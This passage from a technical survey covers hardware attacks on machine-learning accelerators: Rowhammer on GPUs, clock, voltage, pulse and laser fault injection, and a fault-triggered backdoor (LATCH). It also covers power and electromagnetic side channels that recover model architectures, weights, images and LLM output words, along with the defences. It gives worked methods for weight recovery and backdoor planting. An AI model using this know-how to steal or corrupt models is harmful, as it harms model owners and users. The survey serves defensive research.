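| Type of card | Cards tested | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere workstation and desktop cards | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | Yes |
| Other Ampere cards without HBM | A10, laptop RTX 3080 | None |
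| Ampere datacentre cards with HBM | A30, A100 | None |
| Ada, the next generation | RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40, RTX 4090 | None |

The failure to find bit flips on the A100 is weak evidence that the chip is safe, because it was tested only with GPUHammer's method, which produced 19 flips on an A4500 where GPUThor later produced 18,756. The negative result for the A30 is more informative because Lin and colleagues used GPUThor, but they tested only one gigabyte of memory. They had also designed the attack around the tracker in GDDR6, and other memory may have a different one.

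*GPUHammer* cites direct evidence that HBM cells can fail in this way. Researchers controlled HBM2 chips without a GPU and caused bit flips after about 20,000 row activations. The A100's memory may therefore have weak cells that its defences protected. Its memory chips also have built-in ECC, which can hide single-bit flips from anyone looking for them.

There is better evidence that Ada-generation cards resist known attacks. Hu and colleagues hammered eight RTX 6000 Ada cards for six hours each and found no bit flips, and GPUThor found none on several other models. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows whether the cards' defence is stronger or just unfamiliar. On CPUs, new attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that stopped older ones.

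Whether Rowhammer works on the newest datacentre chips is an open question. The Hopper and Blackwell generations use HBM3 and later types of memory, with ECC inside the memory chips. Lin and colleagues leave attacks on these generations to future work, but note that researchers have already defeated similar ECC in DDR5. Datacentre chips from the A100 onwards can confine a detected error to the program that caused it. This should prevent one customer from crashing everyone else's work, but it would not help with an error that the ECC misses. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice lists Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect.

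All of these cards came from NVIDIA, so the results do not show whether Google's TPUs or other companies' accelerators are vulnerable.

### Fixing the memory and limiting the damage

Counting every row's activations would catch the hammered rows that target row refresh misses. The DDR5 standard includes this method, called per-row activation counting. When a row's count reaches a set limit, the memory chip makes the processor pause so that it can refresh the neighbouring rows. Decoys would not help an attacker because each row has its own counter.

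A simpler measure, refresh management, counts the activations in each bank and provides extra time for refreshes when the bank is busy. The GDDR6 standard includes it, but products may not use it, and Hu and colleagues cite research showing that CPUs with DDR5 memory did not. Refresh management can also create a new weakness, because a program can notice when the extra refreshes happen. In *Not so Refreshing* (2025), Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues used this as a side channel in GPU memory.

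Owners cannot add counters to cards they have already bought, but NVIDIA could change its driver. Keeping page tables well away from memory that programs control would make the tables hard to hammer, and putting them in unpredictable places would make the attack slower and less reliable. To protect the host, the driver could check every value it receives from the GPU before using it, as Lin and colleagues recommend. That would block the GPUBreach route to administrator rights even if an attacker had already taken over the GPU. None of these changes would protect the weights, which the attacker could still damage with a bit flip that the ECC fails to correct.

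## Faults caused by voltage, clock signals, electromagnetic pulses and lasers

Rowhammer corrupts numbers stored in memory. An attacker can also make the processor miscalculate by disturbing its power supply or clock signal, or by aiming an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at it. These are all forms of fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors in a chip or its memory. A fault in a calculation often lasts only an instant and leaves the stored weights intact, so a later check of the memory finds nothing wrong.

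### When a circuit runs out of time

A processor works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, small storage cells called registers release their values into a block of logic, such as a multiplier. The outputs change several times before they settle on the right answer. At the next tick, another register stores whatever value it receives, settled or not. Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, give the condition for a correct result as

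*T* ≥ *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄

*T* is the time between clock ticks. The first register takes *t*₁ to release its value, and the slowest route through the logic takes *t*₂. The logic's output must then hold steady for *t*₃ before the next tick, and *t*₄ allows for ticks reaching different registers at slightly different moments. If the sum of these four times exceeds *T*, a timing violation occurs and the second register may store a wrong value.

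Suppose a clock ticks every 2 nanoseconds and the slowest path through the circuit needs 1.8. An attacker who makes one tick arrive early, after 1.5 nanoseconds, gives that path too little time. Faster paths still finish, so only some of the bits are wrong. The next cycle has its normal length.

Lowering the voltage makes the circuit slower instead. According to Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, the delay of a logic gate is proportional to

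*V*/(*V* − *V*ₜ)^*α*

where *V* is the supply voltage, *V*ₜ is the voltage at which a transistor switches on, and *α* is typically between 1 and 2. If *V*ₜ is 0.3 volts and *α* is 1.5, a drop from 1.0 to 0.9 volts slows the circuit by 13 percent. The 1.8-nanosecond path then takes 2.04 nanoseconds and misses the tick.

### Choosing between glitches, pulses and lasers

Clock and voltage glitches affect every circuit that shares the clock or power supply, while electromagnetic pulses and lasers act on a chosen part of the chip. A coil held just above the package induces brief currents in the wires below it. A laser frees electric charge in the silicon and can switch individual transistors. Both methods can change a stored bit directly, even in a circuit whose signals settle well before the next clock edge.

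| Method | Precision | Equipment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Good in time, poor in location | Inexpensive | The clock signal |
| Voltage glitch | Poor in location, less predictable than a clock glitch | Inexpensive | The power supply, or something that can disturb it |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Depends on the size of the probe | Pulse generator and probe | Close to the chip, with the package closed |
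| Laser | Can reach individual cells | Specialised laboratory instruments | The bare silicon, with the package opened |

*SNIFF* (2020), a paper on reverse engineering neural networks with faults, describes glitches as a cheap method of limited precision. They offer limited control over where a fault occurs, but their timing can be very exact. According to *SoK* (2025), an introduction to fault injection, experiments have reproduced precisely timed clock glitches with 100 percent reliability. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) rates clock glitches as more consistent in their effects than voltage glitches, but harder to deploy because the clock is difficult to access.

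### Glitching the clock of a neural network

Lee and colleagues report an experiment on an FPGA accelerator in which an attacker who knew nothing about the model significantly reduced its accuracy by causing glitches in about 0.1 percent of clock cycles. If an accelerator takes a million cycles to classify an image, that small fraction still amounts to about a thousand glitches, each of which can affect many multipliers at once.

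Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection*, tested nine ImageNet models on a Xilinx FPGA. Without knowledge of the models, they caused over 98 percent misclassification on eight of the nine by glitching 10 percent of the computation cycles. With the details of ResNet-50 and its inputs, they could choose which cycles to glitch, and they made it misclassify every test image with glitches in at most 1.7 percent of cycles.

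A single glitch can change the classification if it hits the last step, when the chip picks the highest score. Malik, Aydin and Aysu demonstrated this on an FPGA in *Precision Strike* (2025). The circuit compared the classes' scores one after another, so a glitch at the right moment made it skip the correct class. The attacker could choose which class to remove but not which would replace it.

Glitches can also make a microcontroller skip an instruction. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack on softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. The glitch ended a loop after its first pass, and the device then assigned every input to the first class.

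The FPGA attacks show that a small disturbance at the wrong moment can disrupt a network, but they are weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could cause one. Hommes and colleagues point out that such attacks assume access to the hardware design and control of the chip's internal clock.

### One customer's circuit against another's

On a shared FPGA, an attacker could disturb a victim's power supply without touching the machine. Both customers' circuits draw current through the same wiring, which has resistance *R* and inductance *L*. When the current is *I*, the voltage falls by roughly

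*IR* + *L* × (d*I*/d*t*)

An attacker therefore designs the malicious circuit to draw a lot of current and change the amount abruptly. Capacitors on the board and the chip absorb part of the disturbance, and the rest slows the victim's circuit.

Boutros and colleagues tested this on an Intel Stratix 10, a large datacentre FPGA, with the attacker and victim in separate regions. The design software's estimate of the victim's slowest path included a safety margin averaging 13 percent of the delay. The attack still caused timing violations in simple test circuits at speeds the software rated as safe. Separating the two regions reduced the violations but did not prevent them. One attacking circuit drew so much current at high settings that the whole board crashed.

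The researchers then replaced the test circuits with an accelerator running MobileNet, an image classifier. At the accelerator's safe speed of 540 megahertz, even the strongest attack did not reduce accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images. Without losing accuracy, the researchers could run the accelerator 18 percent faster during an attack and 27 to 31 percent faster without one. The attack used up only some of the spare time, and the network tolerated some errors. But the card was new, and Boutros and colleagues expect the margin to shrink as the transistors age.

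Other attacks have been more successful. *DeepStrike* (2021) used power glitches from a neighbouring circuit against LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, on a PYNQ development board. Boutros and colleagues also cite an attack that corrupted weights as they moved from off-chip memory to the chip. Their own accelerator kept all its weights on the chip, so it was not exposed to this kind of attack. A model too large for on-chip memory would be exposed, so the MobileNet result is weak evidence about large models.

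Cloud companies can scan customers' circuits before loading them, and Amazon rejects a well-known type of oscillator that wastes power. Boutros and colleagues built attacking circuits that contain no such oscillator and would pass a conventional scan. They suggest giving each customer a separate power region in future chips. Their attack assumes that customers share an FPGA, which researchers expected to happen but which was not the usual service in 2020, when they wrote. Amazon then rented each FPGA to one customer at a time.

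### Software control of a GPU's voltage

GPUs adjust their voltage and clock speed to save power, and software on the host can influence the settings. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes an attack called "overdrive" that needed no physical access. It used this control to request combinations of voltage and clock speed outside the chip's specification, causing random errors in running programs.

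Causing random errors is an imprecise way to attack a neural network. Omidi and colleagues lowered the voltage of an RTX 3090, a desktop card, to the lowest level at which it remained stable and repeated a multiplication a billion times. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the fraction part of the numbers, and a trained model's accuracy barely changed. The card could train small image classifiers at 0.81 to 0.84 volts instead of the normal 1.03, with the clock speed unchanged. The researchers wanted these small errors because models trained with them resisted adversarial examples better. An attacker would more likely lower the voltage further for a moment, at a point in the calculation where an error matters.

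Sun, Qiu and colleagues took that approach in *Lightning*. They chose when and where the faults occurred, which reduced the accuracy of networks running on GPUs by an average of 69.1 percent. In 67.9 percent of their targeted attempts, the network gave the wrong answer they had chosen.

The attacker must control the GPU's power settings from the host, which an ordinary cloud customer should not be able to do. Someone with that control can often read or replace the model anyway, so the attack matters most where a trusted execution environment is supposed to protect the model from the machine's administrator. According to the survey, some manufacturers have since disabled software access to these settings.

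### A backdoor that only a fault can trigger

Hommes and colleagues combined a physical fault with a backdoor in an attack they call LATCH. The attacker disturbs the chip while the model is running to create one unusual number inside the network. That number triggers the backdoor, instead of the input pattern that triggers an ordinary one.

The targets were small 8-bit image classifiers on ARM Cortex-M4 microcontrollers, a common type of chip in embedded devices. The attacker first practised on an identical chip to find a fault that reliably set one byte of a feature map to a known value. A feature map is the grid of intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. In several attacks, the known value was 127, the largest a signed byte can hold.

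The attacker then tampers with the model before the victim receives it. In one version, they put the value 127 in the chosen place during a tenth of the training examples and label those examples as class 7. The network learns to answer "7" when this value is present, whatever the image shows. In the other version, which requires no training data, the attacker edits the weights of a finished model so that a high value in that place overrides everything else.

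Once the device is in use, the attacker either holds a probe near the chip and sends an electromagnetic pulse at the right moment or briefly interrupts the supply voltage. The table shows how often attempts produced the intended fault.

| Model and location of the fault | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, one input pixel | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits, first convolution | 20.2% | 99.9% |
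| Digits, second convolution | 17.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, second convolution | 5.8% | 100% |

Whenever the fault succeeded in these tests, the model chose the attacker's class. Pulses aimed at a single multiplication instruction succeeded 13 percent of the time, with a median of six attempts before the first success. At the lowest rate in the table, an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average. That may be acceptable against a camera that classifies the same scene repeatedly, but an attack on a device that makes only one decision would probably fail.

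Without the fault, models trained with the trigger in the second convolution classified 99.4 percent of digits and 84.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about as well as clean models. The same fault had no noticeable effect on a clean model, because one wrong intermediate value is not enough to change the answer. Neither testing the model on normal hardware nor testing the hardware with a clean model would therefore reveal the backdoor.

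Hommes and colleagues tried four established backdoor detectors. One, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small change to the input that would force every image into the same class. All four detected the backdoor in the digit model when the trigger was an input pixel, but only one did when the trigger was in the second convolution. For CIFAR-10, three detected the pixel trigger and none detected the one in the second convolution. They also adapted another detector, STRIP, to use the fault in its tests. The adapted version found the backdoor almost every time but also rejected nearly all legitimate inputs.

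These tests used models with the trained backdoor. The edited version may be easier to find by inspecting the weights, because the attacker sets whole groups of them to zero and a few to the maximum. A buyer who could compare the file with the developer's original would also notice the edits, but not a backdoor planted during the original training.

LATCH requires an attacker who can tamper with the model and later get close to the device. The researchers made the timing easier by having their own program signal when the target operation began. A real attacker would have to detect that moment from outside, for example from the chip's power use, which the researchers consider harder but feasible.

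### Recovering weights from wrong answers

A fault can also reveal a secret weight, because the size of the error depends on the number that the fault disturbed. Suppose the score for one class is

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

and the attacker knows the inputs *x* to this layer but not the weights *w* or the constant *b*. If a fault reverses the sign of the first product, the score becomes *z*′ = *z* − 2*w*₁*x*₁, so

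*w*₁ = (*z* − *z*′)/(2*x*₁)

If *x*₁ is 0.5 and the score falls from 1.3 to 0.9, then *w*₁ is 0.4. The attacker repeats this for each weight. Many models return probabilities instead of scores, but the calculation still works because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding scores.

Lee and colleagues describe an attack of this kind in which the attacker must know the model's architecture and see its outputs. Publishing only the winning class would hide most of the numerical difference.

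Hommes and colleagues cite another method, in which a laser forces a chosen bit of a weight to 1 as a microcontroller loads it. If the model's output changes, the bit must have been 0. If the output stays the same, the bit may already have been 1, or it may not have mattered for that input. The attacker therefore needs inputs close to a decision boundary.

Reading every weight this way is practical only for small models. Eight billion 8-bit weights contain 64 billion bits, and reading them all would take about two years at one bit per run and a thousand runs a second. An attacker might still want to read a few layers that a company has trained privately on top of a public model.

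### How much applies to datacentre chips

None of these experiments used pulses or lasers on a datacentre GPU or TPU. The closest target was Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small commercial accelerator. According to Hommes and colleagues, 21 percent of electromagnetic pulses in one study caused the device to misclassify, even without inside knowledge of the model.

The physics is the same in larger chips, but precise attacks like LATCH would be much harder. A Cortex-M4 handles one small operation at a time, so a well-timed fault can change one known number, whereas a GPU runs thousands of operations at once. A clock cycle lasted about 31 nanoseconds on the microcontroller that received the pulses and 0.5 nanoseconds on the RTX 3090, so hitting a particular cycle would require timing roughly 60 times finer. The attacker would also have to enter the datacentre and work around the cooling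 equipment that covers the chip.

Attacks through a shared power supply don't transfer directly from FPGAs to GPUs either. A customer on a shared FPGA can design a circuit to waste power, while a GPU customer can only run programs on circuits the manufacturer designed. A program can still cause sudden changes in power use, but none of the studies described here tested whether that could corrupt another customer's work on the same GPU. For datacentres, the threat in this group with the strongest evidence is the misuse of voltage and frequency controls by someone who already controls the host.

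### Detecting a fault and checking the result

A chip can include circuits that detect the disturbance. Boutros and colleagues propose placing small timing detectors around an FPGA. Each sends a signal through a chain of gates and raises an alarm if the signal arrives late, so that the accelerator can slow its clock before its own circuits fail. Razor, a design described in *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021), monitors the chip's working circuits instead. It adds latches that read the most vulnerable paths slightly later than usual. If the later value differs, the first reading came too early, and the chip can correct the error.

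These sensors detect slow signals, so they may miss a laser that changes a stored bit without delaying anything. Extra latches also take up space on every path they protect. *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring* (Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori, 2026) proposes using voltage measurements to detect faults while a network runs, and argues that conventional methods often miss faults in the logic or add too much overhead.

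Repeating the calculation detects more kinds of fault. Feng, Ye and colleagues note in *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification* that some existing defences duplicate the whole model and compare the results, which roughly doubles the computation. The comparison would miss an attack that causes the same error in both copies.

Hommes and colleagues make identical errors less likely by disguising each copy with a different random number *r*. For a multiplication followed by an addition, they use

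*ab* + *c* = [(*a* + *r*)*b* + *c*] − *rb*

The chip calculates the right-hand side twice, with a new *r* each time, and raises an alarm if the answers differ. The researchers used 500 electromagnetic pulses to test a similar check on the copying of input pixels. Of these pulses, 21.4 percent set off the alarm, and none produced an undetected fault of the kind the attacker needed.

Protecting multiplication this way takes ten instructions instead of one. Because multiplication is most of a model's computation, this would make the model about ten times slower. Two well-placed faults could also defeat the check. The researchers' equipment could not deliver a second strong pulse soon enough, but they note that other commercial equipment can.

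Checking a property of the result takes much less computation. Softmax probabilities should add up to one, so a different total reveals a fault in that step. The check would miss LATCH, because softmax itself works correctly on the scores it receives.

A matrix multiplication *y* = *Wx* has a similar property. The sum of all the outputs must equal the dot product of *W*'s column sums and *x*. If the chip stores precomputed column sums, the check adds about one row of work, or 0.02 percent for a matrix with 4,096 rows. Integer sums can match exactly, but floating-point sums need a tolerance for rounding, which lets small errors through. The check also cannot detect a value that was wrong before the multiplication, such as the altered pixel in the simplest version of LATCH.

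## Recovering models and inputs from power use and electromagnetic emissions

An attacker can also learn secrets, such as a model's architecture, its weights or a user's input, without disturbing the chip. While the chip runs the model, the attacker measures its power use or picks up its electromagnetic emissions with a small probe. Fault detectors offer no protection because they react to late signals and wrong results, and this attack causes neither.

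### Why power use depends on the data

A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Raising the voltage draws charge from the power supply, while a wire that keeps its value draws very little. The power used for switching is roughly

*P* = *a* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the capacitance of the wires (how much charge they hold per volt), *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency, and *a* is the share of wires that go from low to high in each cycle. The capacitance, voltage and frequency stay fairly steady while a program runs, but *a* depends on the numbers that the chip is processing.

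Attackers can't count every wire that switches, so they estimate. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) uses two common estimates. The Hamming weight is the number of 1s in a binary value, and it often predicts the power needed to send that value along a bus. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when one value replaces another, which suits a register. For example, if a register holding 9 (1001) receives 15 (1111), the Hamming distance is 2.

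A changing current also produces a changing magnetic field, which a small coil can pick up. A coil next to one part of the chip mostly measures that part, whereas a power supply measurement covers everything the supply powers.

### Reading layers from the shape of a trace

A recording of one run, called a trace, can contain hundreds of thousands of measurements. Simple power analysis means reading the trace's shape. Layers do different amounts of work in different patterns, so an attacker can often see where each one starts and ends. On a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with a built-in GPU, Horvath and colleagues could tell two convolutional layers apart by eye. They could also see the stages within a layer, because the signal dropped almost to zero between them.

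The effect of a single weight is far too small to see this way. Correlation power analysis instead uses many traces recorded with known inputs. The attacker guesses the weight, predicts how power use should change from one input to the next, and checks the prediction against the measurements. The attacker must know the model's architecture and the order of the chip's calculations.

### Finding one weight by correlation

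Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by five known inputs, and an attacker measures the power each time a product appears. The attacker has narrowed the weight to 3, 5 or 7. For each candidate, they calculate the five products and count the 1s in each product's binary form. For example, a weight of 3 and an input of 11 give 33, or 100001 in binary, which has two 1s.

| Known input | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if the weight is 5 | 1s if the weight is 7 | Measured power |
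|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 13.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13.1 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.9 |
| 13 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 14.2 |
| **Correlation** | 0.98 | −0.95 | 0.32 | |

The last row compares each column of predictions *p* with the measurements *m*, using the standard correlation coefficient:

*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²]

Here *p̄* and *m̄* are averages. The coefficient is near 0 when predictions and measurements are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit uses. The predictions for a weight of 3 fit the measurements best, so the attacker picks 3.

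Five measurements would be too few in practice, because a wrong candidate can match by chance. Some wrong candidates would remain even with more measurements. Doubling a binary number only shifts its digits to the left, so a weight of 6 would give the same counts as a weight of 3 for every input.

The attacker can get around this by using the chip's running total. A chip usually adds each product to the sum of the earlier ones, and if the attacker knows that sum, the predictions for weights of 3 and 6 differ. With an earlier sum of 1 and an input of 3, the new totals are 10 (1010) and 19 (10011), which have two and three 1s. The attacker can then recover the weights one at a time, using the known ones to calculate the next sum.

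### How parallel arithmetic adds noise

The attacker can measure only the combined power of all the arithmetic units working at once. If *N* units process unrelated data and their power use varies equally, a perfect prediction for one unit has a correlation with the total of only

1/√*N*

With 100 units, that is 0.1. The number of traces needed to detect a correlation *r* grows roughly as 1/*r*², so the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces as for a single unit.

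However, accelerators often multiply one weight by several inputs at once. If *k* of the *N* units use the target weight and the attacker predicts their combined power, the correlation rises to √(*k*/*N*). With *k* = 16 and *N* = 100, the correlation is 0.4, and the attacker needs only about six times as many traces as for a single unit running alone.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU built to multiply matrices. In the program they attacked, one instruction produced 16 results that depended on the same weight, so their predictions covered all 16.

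### Recovering an architecture

*CSI NN*, published in 2019 by Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek, was one of the earliest attacks of this kind on neural networks. They measured electromagnetic emissions from two microcontrollers, which have much less parallel activity than an accelerator. According to a survey in *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), the attack recovered the number of layers and neurons in simple networks, the functions applied to the neurons' outputs, and some of the weights. It did not identify some details of convolutional layers, such as how far the filter moves at each step.

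*TPUXtract* recovered nearly all of these details from Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator whose internal design is secret. Kurian and colleagues removed the board's fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's surface, and put the probe where the signal was strongest. They assumed the attacker knows which software the device uses and the size of the model's inputs. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's answers, but must be able to run other models on the same equipment.

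The method depends on that last ability. A layer can have any of 5,530 configurations, which differ in features such as type, size and number of filters. The attacker runs a test model for each configuration, records one trace of it, and finds the best match for the start of the victim's trace. They then fix the first layer and repeat the process for the second. Two layers have about 30.6 million possible combinations, but going one layer at a time requires only 11,060 tests.

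Across 18 models, the attack correctly identified an average of 99.91 percent of the details, with no errors on 14 models. In one of the others, it identified a layer of 965 neurons as having 963. Each layer took about three hours, so the 75-layer version of ResNet-50 would take more than nine days.

Many modern networks contain layers that combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the trace does not directly show which two. The researchers could sometimes identify them by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, but a real attacker would need another attack to change the weights. For the accuracy tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

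The tested models also had public designs, so their architectures were not secret. The attack matters more for a company with a private design, or as preparation for stealing the weights. The researchers reported the vulnerability to Google, according to their university, NC State.

### Recovering weights

Many early attacks on weights targeted slow FPGAs and very simple number formats. In 2020, for example, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu used power measurements to recover the weights of a binarised network, in which each weight is a single bit. Their FPGA ran at 24 megahertz, and they assumed the attacker knew the network's architecture.

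*BarraCUDA* extended weight recovery to GPUs. Horvath and colleagues attacked two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which manufacturers build into products such as cameras and drones. The attacker knows the model's architecture and has an identical board to practise on. The researchers removed the heat sinks, cooled the boards with a fan, and held a probe beside capacitors near the chip. Their main target was EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier.

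*Kraken* later attacked one of the same boards while it used its Tensor Cores, running a smaller network with two layers.

| Study | Board | Weights | Recovered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 16-bit | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers | Up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit | 316 weights from one layer | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | 8-bit | All 288 weights of one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |

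The 8-bit weights were harder to recover in one respect, because the Orin Nano can add four 8-bit products in a single step. The attacker may therefore have to guess four weights together, with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero leaves only 256 candidates for the remaining weight. An attacker who supplies the images can do this in the first layer, but it is much harder in deeper layers, where the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers.

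Quantisation can also give the attacker a little information about the weights before the attack begins. If the scale is set so that the largest weight in a group becomes 127 or −127, as in the earlier 8-bit example, every group must contain at least one of these values.

Neither study copied a whole model. In *BarraCUDA*, recording traces from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and recovering each weight then took about six minutes of computation. The same traces can be used for every weight, but recovering a million weights would take about 11 years on one machine. The computation is easy to split among many machines, so Horvath and colleagues consider a well-funded attacker able to extract moderate-sized models. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

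*Kraken* compares its results with the "millions" of traces that *BarraCUDA* needed, but *BarraCUDA* also reported an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, so the improvement is smaller than the comparison suggests. However, Tensor Cores are a harder target, and the clock ran almost 50 percent faster. When Horvath and colleagues combined three moments at which the chip used the same weight, they found one weight with just over 10,000 traces.

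As with fault attacks, a thief who already has the public base model would need to recover only the privately trained part. With LoRA, a common way to adapt language models, that part is a relatively small set of values.

### Larger GPUs and greater distances

Removing a heat sink and holding a probe against a chip is conspicuous, so Horvath and colleagues also tried measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions from farther away. They placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, with a sheet of glass between them. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights.

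The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, because each token required another pass through the network. Recovering weights was much harder. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and wanted the last, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. Information about the weights therefore reaches the antenna, but the researchers say that exploiting it is not yet practical.

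Attackers also find it harder to choose useful inputs for language models. They can set parts of an image to zero, but a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, and they can't zero individual numbers in that list.

None of these experiments recovered weights from a datacentre GPU. The survey in *TPUXtract* lists an attack on NVIDIA's K40, an old server card, but that attack revealed only the arrangement of a network's layers and also relied on tapping a bus. The methods used on the Jetson boards might extend to datacentre chips, but *BarraCUDA* suggests an attacker might need several probes to cover all the active multiprocessors. For now, stealing weights through power or electromagnetic measurements is mainly a risk for devices an attacker can take away and open.

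### Recovering input images

A user's input image can be easier to recover than the model's weights, because an outline may be enough. The first layer of an image classifier slides a filter directly across the pixels. Over a plain background, the filter receives almost the same numbers at each step, so few bits change and the chip uses less power. At the edge of an object, the numbers change sharply and power use jumps. An attacker can reconstruct a silhouette by marking where these jumps occur.

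Lee and colleagues describe such attacks on handwritten digits and on medical images with plain backgrounds. The attacker has to know enough about the architecture to find the first layer in the trace, but doesn't need the weights. Practising with known images makes the reconstruction more accurate. A photograph of a busy street would be much harder to recover, since it has edges almost everywhere.

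Most of this work used FPGAs. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, cite an attack on cloud FPGAs that stole input data remotely through power measurements. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, have since used electromagnetic measurements to attack inputs on Google's Edge TPU. They point out that edge devices often handle faces, fingerprints and other biometric data. A user may therefore lose privacy even if the model's weights are public.

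### Recovering words from a language model

Someone with a probe near a device running a language model may be able to recover parts of a conversation, even if it is never sent over the internet. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5. The Pi ran the model on its CPU, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about accelerators.

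The attack targeted the last step before the model chooses a token. At that point the model has summarised the text so far in a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a large matrix to score each of 128,256 possible tokens. The calculation took about 22 milliseconds at the speed used, which gave the attacker a long signal to study.

The researchers recorded more than 2,400 traces of the model producing each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". They converted the traces into images showing how the signal's frequencies changed over time, and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier identified the word in a new trace 97.2 percent of the time. When trained on only 250 traces per word, it was right 89 percent of the time.

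That attack can only choose among the 50 words. To recover others, the researchers trained a second network to estimate the hidden state, then used the public model's matrix to score every token. This version identified 94.3 percent of the words it had trained on. For 25 new words, the correct one was among the top 100 candidates 67 percent of the time but never among the top five. The attacker would therefore often learn the general subject but not the exact word.

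Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the user's request from the estimated hidden state and recovered its key word 88.7 percent of the time. But every request asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word, so the test shows little about recovering an ordinary conversation.

Laboratory conditions also helped. The researchers fixed the processor's clock speed and used a signal from their own program to find the right part of each trace. The test traces came from the same collection as the training traces, whereas an attacker recording a different device on another day would face more variation. Alhalawani and colleagues expect GPUs to be harder targets because they run faster and do more work in parallel.

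### Masking and shuffling

Masking protects a value by splitting it into random shares. To hide an input *x*, the chip picks a random number *r* and multiplies the weight *w* by each share separately:

*wx* = *wr* + *w*(*x* − *r*)

In 8-bit arithmetic, numbers wrap around at 256. Suppose *x* = 5, *w* = 3 and *r* = 200. The other share is 5 − 200 = −195, which wraps around to 61. Multiplying each share by *w* gives 200 × 3 = 600, which wraps around to 88, and 61 × 3 = 183. These products add up to 271, which wraps around to 15, the correct value of 5 × 3. The chip picks a new *r* for every run, so even an attacker who knows *x* can't predict the number of 1s in either product, and the simple correlation attack fails.

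The two shares together still determine *x*, so an attacker can combine measurements from both, though this usually takes many more traces. Using more shares makes the attack harder still but requires more computation. Two shares double the number of multiplications, and splitting the weights as well quadruples it.

Setting negative values to zero is harder because the chip must determine whether the whole value is negative without recombining the shares, and neither share reveals this on its own. Designers use special circuits for this step.

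Shuffling randomizes the order of the calculations. If a weight may be used at any of 16 moments, an attacker who measures only one of them sees the right calculation one time in 16. The correlation falls to about a sixteenth of its original value, and the attacker needs roughly 256 times as many traces. If the attacker instead adds together the measurements from all 16 moments, the correlation falls only to about a quarter, and the attack needs 16 times as many traces.

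Masking and shuffling within a layer leave the order of the layers unchanged, so they do much less to hide the architecture than to hide the weights.

*BarraCUDA* suggests a lower-overhead way to make the attack harder on 16-bit models. A chip normally starts each sum at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it started with the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which would raise the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³². This wouldn't work for the 8-bit models in the study, because they stored the bias in a different format from the running total.

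According to Horvath and colleagues, metal shielding should keep an antenna across the room from picking up the device's emissions. It is much less useful against someone who owns the device and can open it.

### Protecting chips already in use

Masking and shuffling are difficult to add to a finished accelerator. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) explain in *No TPU Left Behind* that shuffling relies on the chip doing its calculations in sequence, while masking needs special logic. The Edge TPU doesn't calculate in sequence, lacks that logic, and can't run a simple "if" instruction.

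Their alternative is to train several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, and choose among them at random for every input. For convolutional layers, this defence takes a lot of computation because the chip has to calculate all the versions and multiply the unwanted results by zero.

| Model | Layers protected | Versions of each | Increase in running time | Increase in model size |
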